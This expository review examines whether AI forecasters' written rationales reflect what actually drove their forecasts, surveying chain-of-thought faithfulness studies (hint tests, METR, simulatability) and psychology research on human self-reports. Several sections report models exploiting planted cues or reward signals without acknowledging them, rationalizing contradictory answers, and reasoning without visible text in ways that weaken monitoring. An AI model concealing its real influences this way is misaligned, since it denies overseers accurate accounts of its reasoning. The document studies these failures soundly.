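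The same models forecast the same matches with and without search, so the comparison shows that access to search changed what the rationales mentioned. Search also improved the average Brier score from 0.535 to 0.512 on the 0-to-2 scale. But the comparison does not show which of the new facts improved the forecasts. A model could take its probabilities from the betting odds and then write about an injured striker. The label would correctly record that the rationale mentions an injury, even though the injury had no effect on the number.

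Schröder and colleagues warn against reading the labels as evidence of causal influence. They asked the models for "a concise reason only" and told them not to reveal hidden reasoning, so they never requested a full account. Search logs could help a little by exposing rationales that describe checking the latest team news when the model never searched. The logs showed a search in 84.5% of the forecasts where the model could search, with rates ranging from 48.4% for one model to 100% for others.

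*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) examined how closely the labels track the numbers in estimates of risk. It adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates with reasons, read an anonymous summary of the group's views and then revise. The experts were five runs of a language model, each with a different professional role. One set of tasks asked how AI would change ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. The model gave numbers with written rationales, but these were not event forecasts, because such quantities have no outcome to score.

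Lorenz and Fritz labelled 1,862 rationales from a human panel and from panels of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. The labels covered 11 patterns of reasoning, such as starting from the given baseline or naming a technical limit. The panel and the task together explained 27.1% of the variation in the estimated increases. Adding all 11 patterns raised this to 28.9%.

One task suggests why the patterns added so little. The panels estimated how many ransomware actors there would be, from a baseline of 10, if attackers had the most capable AI considered. The final median was 27 for GPT-5.1, 175 for Opus and 30 for the humans. Yet every final rationale from both model panels named limits such as law enforcement or a saturated market. The label records that a rationale mentions a limit, but not how high the model thinks it is. A reader who knows which kinds of reasons a rationale contains therefore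 still knows very little about why the number is 27 and not 175, but the small gain from 27.1% to 28.9% does not prove that the stated reasons were false.

In another task, some rationales left out the step that determined the number. The briefing stated that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that the average payment is $550,000. The task was meant to ask about the average among victims who pay, but four of the five panelists in each model panel started from roughly $165,000, the average across all victims (30% of $550,000). At least one GPT-5.1 rationale included this arithmetic. Three of the Opus reasoning traces also gave the $165,000 figure, but the Opus rationales left it out and mentioned only things like "modest increases".

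The misreading then spread through the Opus panel. The only panelist that had started from $550,000 first estimated $575,000, but cut this to $275,000 after the summary showed that its estimate was an outlier.

When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the task to make clear that it concerned victims who pay, every first-round estimate for the least capable AI came within 6% of $550,000. Correcting the misreading moved the numbers as the account in the traces implied, which supports that account. An official who had only the original Opus rationales would have read sensible remarks about attackers' abilities and seen no sign that most of the estimates started from less than a third of the intended figure.

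## How well other language models report their own reasoning

Eternis-Forecaster is one small model, while the leading forecasting systems run on large general-purpose models. Researchers have tested many general-purpose models on exam questions, geography, medical records and moral dilemmas, but disagree about how far to trust the models' written reasoning.

Early research questioned whether language models reach their answers through the reasoning they write. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer that a supposed expert favoured. They compared similar cases that differed in such a feature, as *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains, and found that it changed the answers although the written reasoning never mentioned it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*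 (2023), Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning itself, for example by cutting it short or inserting mistakes, and checked whether the answer changed. The answers depended on the reasoning much more for some tasks than for others. They also depended on it more in a model with 13 billion parameters than in much smaller or larger ones, according to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, a later attempt to repeat the work. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought still treated it as a way to interpret the model.

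### The hint test

Turpin and colleagues' design led to what researchers now call the hint test. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question and records the answer, then asks again with a cue that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours B. If the model switches to B, the cue presumably caused the switch. The researcher then checks whether the reasoning trace acknowledges the cue:

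acknowledgment rate = switches where the trace acknowledges the cue / all switches to the cued answer

Only runs in which the model changed its answer count. The test is appealing because the researcher planted the influence and so knows at least one thing that should appear in the text.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue in only 25% of the cases where the cue had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Traces that left out the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

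*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts another Anthropic result, in which a model rewarded only for its final answer learned to exploit the cues but mentioned them in its traces less than 2% of the time. This is worrying for forecasting because AlphaBet was also rewarded for its forecasts and not for its account of how it reached them.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). Each model answered 498 questions with each of six kinds of cue, and all six cues for a question pointed to the same wrong answer. The models switched to that answer in 10,276 of the 35,856 runs with a cue, or 29%. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each trace acknowledged the cue as something the answer depended on. The overall acknowledgment rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size did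 little to predict the rate, but the kind of cue mattered a lot. The table leaves out the sixth kind, which reordered the options and added no text for a trace to cite.

| Cue pointing to the wrong answer | Acknowledgment rate |
|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this answer | 69.9% |
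| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgment. Young also used a more lenient method, which accepted any trace containing certain phrases and sent only the unclear ones to a panel of three models. It counted 97.3% of traces as acknowledging the professor, compared with 53.9% under the stricter method. A trace can mention the professor's view and then present the answer as the result of independent reasoning.

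The wording of the cues matters too. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's study and 39% in Anthropic's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit cues, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. We therefore can't treat either figure as the rate at which DeepSeek-R1 reports its influences.

### What reaches the reader

The hint test usually examines the reasoning trace, but a customer who buys a forecast may see only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the two in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading cue. Words related to the cue appeared only in the trace in 55.4% of cases, in both texts in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%. The trace-only share varied widely between models. It was 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 93.0% for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, whose 819 answers contained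 no cue words.

The 55.4% figure probably overestimates how often a model conceals an influence. Some of Young's search words, such as "source" and "consistent", could easily appear by chance in a trace thousands of words long. The prompt also told the models to select an answer and didn't ask them to list what had influenced them. They might have mentioned more of the cues if asked for a full rationale.

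Still, the gap matters because the makers of many leading models withhold the reasoning trace. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives customers of its reasoning models a summary instead of the raw text, and that some Anthropic models show no reasoning by default. A company that builds a forecaster on another company's model may therefore be unable to compare the forecaster's rationales with the original traces.

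### Contradictions without a planted cue

One objection to hint tests is that real users rarely plant misleading cues. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) tested models without such cues. They asked pairs of opposite questions in separate conversations, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X. In each pair, one answer must be yes and the other no.

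Gemini 2.5 Flash gave inconsistent answers to a pair of questions about the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river is south of the salt flat, it reasoned correctly that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents and again answered no. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second. Other models changed the facts between the two conversations in a pair, for example by giving the same film different release dates.

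Arcuschin and colleagues tested 4,834 pairs of questions and collected ten answers to each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general lean toward yes or no on similar questions. The rate of unfaithful pairs was 13.49% for GPT-4o mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

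DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are the same models that failed to mention most of the cues in Anthropic's hint test. The results don't conflict, because the rates have different denominators. The hint test counts only cases where a cue changed the answer, while Arcuschin and colleagues divided by all pairs, including the many on which a model had no reason to answer wrongly.

It is also uncertain whether these contradictions are rationalizations. A change of wording may lead a model to recall different facts, in which case each text could accurately describe an inconsistent process. Arcuschin and colleagues think rationalization is more likely, partly because their probes could detect some of the lean toward yes or no before the reasoning began. Whatever the cause, the argument about continents looks passable on its own, so a reader would need to see the answer to the opposite question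 to notice the problem.

### Predicting a model from its explanation

The strongest evidence in favour of models' explanations comes from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which instead tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases, as a faithful explanation should. If a model attributes a diagnosis to the patient's age, an observer can guess that the diagnosis might change for a younger patient, and the researchers can check whether it does.

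They gave a model a case, such as a description of a patient, and recorded its answer and explanation. Five other language models then predicted its answer to a similar case, first without the explanation and then with it. The cases came from seven existing datasets on subjects such as heart disease, staff turnover and moral dilemmas, and the similar case usually differed in no more than two features. The measure, Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG), is

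NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose observers predict 80 of 100 similar cases correctly without explanations and 86 with them. The gain is 6 percentage points out of a possible 20, so the NSG is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. An NSG of 100% would mean perfect prediction with the explanations, and a negative NSG would mean that the explanations made predictions less accurate overall.

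All 18 models tested had positive scores, from 11.0% to 36.5%, so the best explanations removed about a third of the observers' errors. Scores varied by subject, from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. Models answer inconsistently, which made some, but not most, of the remaining errors unavoidable. An observer who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question could have scored 77.8%, compared with 35.6% using its explanations.

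An explanation might help an observer because it is sensible, even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations helped observers more in all five model families, which suggests that they contain some information about the model that an outsider lacks.

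But the advantage was small. For the GPT-5 family, the models' own explanations scored 35.9% and the substitutes 31.7%. An outsider's justification of the same answer thus provided nearly nine-tenths of the benefit, and a larger share in the other families. This doesn't show that the original explanations are false, since the outsider may have used the same criteria. But a text can achieve a high NSG largely by justifying the answer well, even if it doesn't report what caused the answer.

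Some explanations also led all five observers to make the wrong prediction, which Mayne and colleagues call egregiously unfaithful. This happened in roughly 5 to 15% of cases, depending on the model, including 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Each model answered each question only once, so such cases may be partly due to chance, although Claude Opus 4.5 behaved the same way in this dilemma.

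### Informative traces that leave things out

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, argues that hint tests are too strict. It describes the reasoning trace as a scratchpad that the model uses for difficult work. A model can use a simple cue like "the answer is A" without writing it down, but it needs somewhere to work out a complicated clue.

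To test this, METR gave three models maths problems that they had failed in all ten attempts, with a clue to each answer. The answers were whole numbers, which made a lucky guess unlikely, so a model that answered correctly must have used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from plain statements to puzzles hidden in emails. In 21,272 runs, the models could not use the clue without written reasoning. METR found only three of these runs where the trace plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue.

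This result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. In one of METR's invented examples, a trace attributes a sum to a dream and then works through it correctly. The trace counts as faithful because it includes all the steps, even though it gives a false source. When METR required the trace to mention the clue, the models were unreliable even on complex clues. Someone who wants to challenge a forecast often needs to know the source.

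METR also tested whether a reader could tell that a model had used a clue. The reader, OpenAI's o3, saw the problem and the trace but not the clue, and it caught 99.3% of the runs that had used one. The traces often didn't mention the simplest clues, but o3 detected their use almost as well, presumably because the right answer appeared without a proper solution. It also wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs that had not used a clue. If only one run in twenty had used one, about 42% of the flagged runs would be false positives. That may be acceptable for deciding which runs to investigate, but it would be a poor basis for penalizing anyone.

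### Why both sides can be right

A model that diagnoses heart disease might explain a diagnosis by citing the patient's age and type of chest pain, which do influence its diagnoses, but omit a professor's opinion that a researcher planted in the prompt and that changed its answer. Suppose that seeing this explanation raises an observer's correct predictions of the model's diagnoses for 100 similar patients from 80 to 86, an NSG of 30%. The omission doesn't affect those predictions because none of the 100 prompts contains a professor's opinion. The same explanation fails the hint test because it doesn't mention the opinion that changed the answer.

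The hint test counts omissions of one planted influence, while NSG measures how much an explanation helps on average in ordinary cases. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava argue that hint tests confuse incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones, since any short narrative must leave out much of what a model computes. When they allowed models more computation when answering, the models mentioned the hint more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. They conclude that tight length limits cause much of the apparent unfaithfulness.

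But accountability also depends on what a rationale leaves out. If the health official refuses an applicant because of a 7% forecast, the applicant is disputing one decision and gains little from knowing that the system's explanations help on average. If the rationale omits the factor that decided the forecast, the applicant will argue against the wrong reasons. Mayne and colleagues warn that an average may not be enough where safety requires a guarantee about the worst case.

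### Leading models need the text less

Hint tests have also become harder to run on some of the newest models. Mayne and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 often ignored the planted cues and that Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When a model ignores the cues, researchers have no switched answers with which to check whether its written reasoning mentions them. Such a model is less susceptible to these cues, but this is no evidence that its text reports other influences. The models in Young's study still followed the cues often enough to test, between 20.2% and 44.6% of the time on average.

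More seriously, leading models can now do much more reasoning without writing any of it down. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests such models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected. The institute gave models maths problems and allowed no written working. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had only solved problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes.

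Ordinary progress seems to make models better at reasoning without visible text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined models at different stages of training. Models that predicted text better after initial training also reasoned better without visible text, and some changes to the models' architecture added to the effect. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gives more evidence for this link and urges all leading laboratories to publish their figures.

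This weakens METR's reassurance, which was strongest for work that a model could not do without the text. A model that can solve a 40-minute maths problem without writing out its reasoning can perhaps weigh five short articles about nasal sprays the same way. As with forced answering, this would not prove that the model ignores what it writes, but a reader can no longer assume that the model had to write out any of its reasoning to reach a difficult judgment.

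Mayne and colleagues expect models to rely less and less on written explanations to reach their answers, and conclude that researchers should test whether an explanation is accurate even if it played no part in producing the answer. This is reasonable, because a model that reaches an answer without writing out its reasoning can still explain it accurately afterward.

### What carries over to forecasting

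These tests are harder to apply to forecasts because there is no single right answer for a cue to overturn. A switch from A to B on a multiple-choice exam is easy to see, but if a professor's opinion moves the colds forecast from 7% to 9%, the change is small enough to be random variation, and either number is defensible. METR's method does not transfer easily either, because it relied on problems that the model could not solve without the clue, whereas a model can always produce some probability without a clue.

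Several small influences can also add up to a large one. Suppose five articles each raise the log-odds of the colds forecast by 0.2. Any one of them alone would move it from 7% to 8.4%, but together they move it to 17%. Removing one article would then lower the forecast by only about 3 points, to 14%, and that drop is below the 5-point cutoff in the Eternis tests. A rationale could therefore leave out all five articles, which together account for more than half of the final forecast, and none of the omissions would count as high-impact.

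Such influences may not leave any visible mistake in the text. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that unfaithful reasoning often involves many small choices, which hidden information can bias while the reasoning stays plausible. A forecaster makes many such choices, including which past projects to compare Intercept with, how much to discount a company's own timetable and whether to call a risk "modest" or "serious". A slight bias in each could change the forecast a great deal, and a reader checking the logic would find no errors.

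The two cues that Young's models acknowledged least often have close counterparts in forecasting. A market price in the prompt resembles the professor's opinion, because both are outside judgments that the model has good reason to respect. A probability saved from an earlier round of research resembles the model's supposed earlier answer. The rates from exam questions are not estimates for forecasts, but they are a reason to check whether a rationale mentions the price and the earlier probability whenever the system supplied them.

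Mayne and colleagues' method is the easiest of these to adapt, although their main tests covered only choices between two answers. An observer could read the colds rationale, predict what the forecast would be if the ultraviolet trial had cut infections by half, and compare that prediction with the system's new forecast. The observer could infer from FutureSearch's four reasons that the forecast would be higher, but not whether it would be 8% or 30%.

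## How people explain and justify their own judgments

A consultant paid to forecast colds would, like an AI, give an official a number and a few paragraphs of reasons. Those reasons might also omit what influenced the number, so a fair assessment of AI rationales depends partly on how accurately people report their own reasons.

### Four identical pairs of stockings

The best-known evidence that people can be wrong about the reasons for their own judgments comes from Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In what looked like a consumer survey, they asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality, and why. The four pairs were identical, but people chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it might have had an effect when the interviewer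 asked.

Another experiment they describe is closer to forecasting. Sixty students guessed how the average University of Michigan student would behave in three experiments, and some of them first learned how one randomly chosen person had behaved. That information strongly influenced the guesses in some cases and had no effect in others, but the students said they had relied on it moderately in every case. A forecaster who reports giving "some weight" to the market price could be similarly wrong about how much it influenced the forecast.

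Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain a judgment by inferring what would plausibly cause it, using theories that most people in their culture share, rather than by remembering how they made it. Someone who says they enjoyed a party because they liked the guests may simply be giving the usual reason for enjoying parties. On this view, self-reports are correct when the real cause happens to be obvious.

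Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having participants read a long file on a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts, such as whether she had excellent academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. Participants rated her on four qualities and reported how each fact had affected each rating. Observers who had not read the file guessed how such facts would affect someone's ratings. The table shows how participants' reports correlated with the actual effects and with the observers' guesses.

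| Judgment of the applicant | Reports and actual effects | Reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy toward clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Participants knew what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the observers' guesses were just as accurate (correlation 0.98). For the other qualities, participants' reports were nearly useless, yet still resembled the observers' guesses. Each correlation compares averages for only five facts, so the pattern matters more than the exact values.

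Under Nisbett and Wilson's rule, an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. Nisbett and Bellows's participants did not meet this standard. The language models studied by Mayne and colleagues narrowly met it when compared with unrelated models.

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge in their 1977 paper that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would affect people were no better than the participants' reports. They also acknowledge that some shoppers may have denied that an item's position affected their choice to avoid looking silly.

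### Reasons for a choice nobody made

The stocking experiment shows that position affected the group's choices, but it cannot show that any particular shopper gave a false reason. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to detect false reasons given by individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected. The participant then explained the choice while looking at the wrong face.

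Participants immediately noticed only 46 of 354 swaps, or 13%. Including those they reported noticing in a later interview brought the figure to no more than 26%. Participants with unlimited time to choose noticed more often, but swaps between very different faces were no easier to detect than swaps between similar ones.

Three raters compared the explanations participants gave after the photographs were swapped with those they gave when there was no swap, without knowing which were which. They found no difference in emotion, detail or confidence. After a swap, some participants cited a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman, which cannot have caused their choice. Others cited a feature that only the original face had, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph they now held looked solemn, so they still remembered something about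 their real choice.

Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that later interviews suggested participants had not simply been afraid to speak up. Hall (2010) reports a similar result for taste and smell, where people detected no more than a third of the swaps.

The participants made quick choices about matters of taste with nothing at stake, so the results do not show how often an expert would defend a swapped forecast. But a model asked to explain a statistically corrected forecast, such as the 1.1% for colds, is in much the same position as the participants. The human results suggest that confident, detailed reasons are not evidence that an explanation is genuine.

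### When self-reports are informative

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) defended a more careful use of people's reports of their thinking. In their model, people can report what they were paying attention to, because short-term memory briefly holds it. They cannot report steps that never reached short-term memory, such as how they recognized a face. Practice also makes steps automatic, so an experienced forecaster may have less to report than a beginner.

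The model implies that people should speak while they work or immediately afterward, because a few seconds of other mental work can erase short-term memory. They should describe one particular judgment rather than their general method, and should be asked about something they considered. Reports that meet these conditions can be very consistent with behaviour. In one card-sorting experiment that Ericsson and Simon cite, people's stated reasons matched where they placed the card on all but 2 of 1,962 trials.

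Many of the studies in the 1977 paper did not meet these conditions. In some, participants had to say how they would have reacted in a different situation, which they could not answer from memory of the judgment. An official who asks a consultant why a forecast is 7% and not 20% may be asking the same kind of question. Unless the consultant considered 20% at the time, the reply will be a new inference.

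Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker's remark that a record of someone thinking aloud is fairly reliable for what it contains but not for what it omits. People tend to stop talking when a task becomes difficult, whereas METR's models had to write out their reasoning to use the hardest clues.

*Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) repeats an older objection that the stocking shoppers may have described their method correctly. Shoppers usually examined the pairs from left to right. If they preferred each new pair whenever it seemed at least as good as the one before, they would always end up choosing the right-most pair, because the stockings were identical. They would be wrong that this pair was better, but their report that they had compared quality and had not chosen by position would be correct.

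*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics of introspection confuse the causes of a mental process with the process itself. This may be enough to defend introspection, but it is less useful to someone who wants to challenge a decision. If the order of search results determined which studies a consultant took seriously, the consultant could describe perfectly how they weighed those studies and still leave out the influence that most needed correcting.

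Newell and Shanks list four criteria for an informative self-report. The last column of the table applies them to a consultant's forecast about colds.

| Criterion | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Factors that did not affect the judgment, such as a wish to please, should not affect the report | The consultant does not know which reasons the client would like to hear |
| Relevance | The question concerns information that the person used | The client asks about the evidence the consultant weighed |
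| Immediacy | The report comes during the judgment or soon after it | The consultant writes notes while settling on a number |
| Sensitivity | The person has the same cues when reporting as when judging | The consultant has the same articles at hand |

People can report how they make choices fairly accurately in suitable conditions. Morris, Carlson and colleagues, in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, asked people how much weight they had given to each attribute when choosing between options, then compared the answers with the weights that best fitted each person's actual choices. The average correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.86 across studies. Between a third and a half of participants also correctly identified their overall method of choosing, two to three times as many as expected by chance. A group of decision scientists had predicted that people would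 know much less about their own weights.

Newell and Shanks add that in later research, people predicted their own responses better than observers did. Sher and Winkielman (2014) reply that Newell and Shanks understate the evidence for unconscious influences. That dispute continues, but the later research makes it hard to maintain Nisbett and Wilson's strongest claim, that people know no more than an outsider about why they judged as they did. Nisbett and Wilson's warning that sincere and fluent reasons can be false still holds.

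### Reasons as arguments for an audience

People may give reasons mainly to defend a judgment, not to report how they reached it. Haidt (2001) argues in *The Emotional Dog and its Rational Tail* that this is usual in moral judgment. In one story he uses, an adult brother and sister have sex once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and suffer no harm. Most people immediately say this was wrong, then look for reasons. They mention inbreeding or emotional damage, which the story rules out. When their reasons fail, many still say they just know it is wrong.

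Haidt compares someone who has to justify a moral judgment to a lawyer building a case rather than a judge seeking the truth. When he and his colleagues asked people about other offensive but harmless acts, how much an act bothered people predicted their verdict better than their claims about harm did. Other researchers had found that people who oppose abortion tend to believe that life begins at conception, and took this belief to be the basis of the judgment. Haidt points out that the judgment may have come first and produced the belief.

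Haidt offers his theory as a plausible alternative, not an established fact, and much of his evidence comes from outside moral psychology. Taboo stories provoke strong feelings but leave out the usual reasons for condemnation. They therefore provide little evidence about someone estimating a probability from clinical trials, who has relevant facts to work with.

Mercier and Sperber (2011), in *Why do humans reason?*, propose that reasoning evolved to produce arguments that persuade others and to evaluate the arguments others make. This would explain why people look for support for what they already believe and favour decisions that are easy to justify. In one experiment, people could choose a small heart-shaped chocolate or a larger one shaped like a cockroach. Most chose the cockroach, apparently because choosing more chocolate is easier to defend than a feeling of disgust.

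If Mercier and Sperber are right, one-sided reasoning need not do much harm in a group, because each person makes the best case for their own view and the others look for its faults. Their theory predicts that people will reason better in discussion than alone, and they cite studies that found this. The Wilson Quarterly (2011) summarizes them as saying that people who face no challenge tend to settle for the conclusion that comes most easily to mind, which is often wrong, while in groups the better arguments win over time.

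Godfrey-Smith and Yegnashankaran, in *Reasoning as deliberative in function but dialogic in structure and origin*, accept that groups often find the truth but doubt that this supports Mercier and Sperber's theory that reasoning is for persuasion. If it were, discussion should make people better at defending their views, not more willing to change them. They suggest that private reasoning may instead be an internal version of conversation that helps people reach new conclusions. They concede that Mercier and Sperber's theory better explains why people look for confirmation of their views.

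In another published reply, Maralee Harrell disputes the claim that people evaluate arguments well. Untrained students could identify the conclusion of a simple argument, but without prompting they were poor at identifying the premises and how they supported the conclusion. In another study, people's view of who had the burden of proof depended on who had spoken first. Harrell argues that specific training improves these skills.

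This objection matters more for written rationales than the dispute about evolution does. A one-sided rationale is tolerable if a capable critic answers it, but a customer usually reads the rationale without a critic's reply. Developers can add a critic, as He and colleagues did when they had two copies of a model debate.

### When giving reasons changes the judgment

Having to give reasons may also make judgment worse. *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), co-written by Timothy Wilson of the stocking experiment, describes a study in which 49 students tasted and rated strawberry jams. Before rating them, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others gave reasons for an unrelated decision, their choice of university major. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, the ratings of the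 students who had analysed the jams had a correlation of 0.11 with experts' ratings, compared with 0.55 for the other students.

In a second study, 243 students chose university courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons draws attention to the wrong criteria. A taster may find chunkiness easy to write about, and then give it too much weight when rating a jam.

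The jam tasters' written reasons agreed closely with their ratings, so the tasters may have accurately reported what drove those ratings. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to improve forecasts by demanding faithful reasons, because forcing a forecaster to rely only on what it can write down might make the rationale more faithful but the forecast less accurate. A similar loss of accuracy is possible for models, since Schoenegger and colleagues found that asking them for explicit Bayesian reasoning worsened their forecasts.

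The human evidence is limited, however. Most students tasted all five jams before explaining their opinion of any, so their memories of the tastes may have blurred. In an early version of the study, five people gave their reasons right after tasting each jam, and their ratings matched the experts' more closely, but five people are too few to prove anything. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) also say that giving reasons is most likely to change the attitudes of people who know little about the subject, and that the change need not be for the worse. The danger may therefore be smaller for specialists.

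An experiment with almost 400 participants did not support a related claim, that people make better complex choices after a period of distraction than after conscious thought. About 60% chose the best option whether they deliberated, answered immediately or did a distracting task first. Participants did not have to write down their reasons, though, so the experiment does not show whether the jam result would replicate.

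### How people and models differ

People and models can both give convincing reasons that did not produce their judgments. They differ in how much of the process they can recall, what they stand to lose, whether they remain the same from one question to the next, and how easily others can test what they report.

A person's memory of making a judgment can fade within seconds. A forecasting system can store the full reasoning trace and give it to the model when it writes the rationale, which is an advantage over a consultant who writes up a forecast the next day. But the trace records only what the model wrote, and the hint tests show that this can omit what changed the answer. If a second model writes the rationale and receives only the final figure, it has no record of the process.

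A consultant also has a reputation to protect, which is a reason to avoid careless claims but also to hide embarrassing influences, such as having copied the market price. Expecting to be questioned can change how people form a judgment in the first place. A model has no career to lose if a reader shows that its reasons are false, though its maker has a reputation to protect.

If a consultant dismisses ultraviolet light in one report and relies on it in the next, a client can ask the same person to explain the change. Separate runs of a model share no memory unless the system provides it, so Gemini 2.5 Flash gave each of its contradictory answers about the river and the salt flat without access to the other. Models can, however, be more stable than people over long periods. A consultant's opinions will have changed by 2040, but a company that keeps an exact copy of its model and records could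 still question the same system that gave the 7% forecast.

A consultant who has read about the ultraviolet trial cannot forget it and make the forecast again. Psychologists can compare groups of people who received different information, or infer how much weight one person gives each factor from many similar choices, as Morris and colleagues did. Neither method shows what this consultant would have said about colds without the trial. Courts generally refuse to examine what went on in an official's mind.

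With a model, an investigator can simply run the forecast again without the trial. Using more runs than the Eternis tests did would also make chance less of a problem. If single runs vary as much as GPT-5.4's did, with a standard deviation of 4.1 percentage points, the difference between two averages of n runs has a standard deviation of

4.1 × √(2/n)

This is about 3.3 points with three runs in each condition, but only 1.3 points with 20. A real shift of 5 points would be hard to distinguish from chance with three runs but clear with 20. At $8 a run, which is what the colds forecast cost, 20 runs with the trial and 20 without it would cost $320. The investigator would need saved copies of the other sources and would have to block the trial on every website, because a new search might find the same result elsewhere.

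## Whether readers can tell a sound rationale from a persuasive one

Suppose 40 runs on the colds question showed that the ultraviolet trial had lowered the forecast by 5 percentage points. An official who learned this would still have to decide whether one trial deserved so much weight. A faithful rationale helps only readers who can make that kind of judgment, and they usually have to make it long before anyone knows the outcome.

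Old forecasting tournaments provide a test, because researchers can now compare what people wrote with what happened. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, did this with 55,463 rationales from a tournament on world affairs that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. People wrote all of the rationales, and the median length was 35 words.

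### What accurate forecasters wrote

The researchers listed 60 patterns of reasoning and predicted how each would relate to accuracy. For example, they expected better forecasts from people who used statistics on past cases and worse ones from people who oversimplified the situation. GPT-4o read each rationale with the question and the forecaster's probability, and scored every pattern 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present). A statistical model then combined the scores into one number for each rationale. The researchers tested the model on rationales it had not been trained on.

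They measured the accuracy of a single forecast against the crowd:

accuracy = Brier score of the crowd − Brier score of the forecaster

The crowd's forecast was the median of the previous 11 forecasts by different people, so a positive result means that the forecaster was more accurate than that median. To assess a forecaster's accuracy over a season, the researchers averaged a similar measure across questions.

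The combined score had a correlation of 0.19 with accuracy per forecast and 0.51 per forecaster. Older methods of text analysis reached 0.06 and 0.39. If scores and accuracy both followed a normal distribution, the better-scoring of two rationales would come with the more accurate forecast with probability

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation. That is about 56% for two single forecasts and 67% for two forecasters, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Real accuracy is not normally distributed, so these figures are rough. The correlation per forecast is low partly because of luck, which tends to average out over a season.

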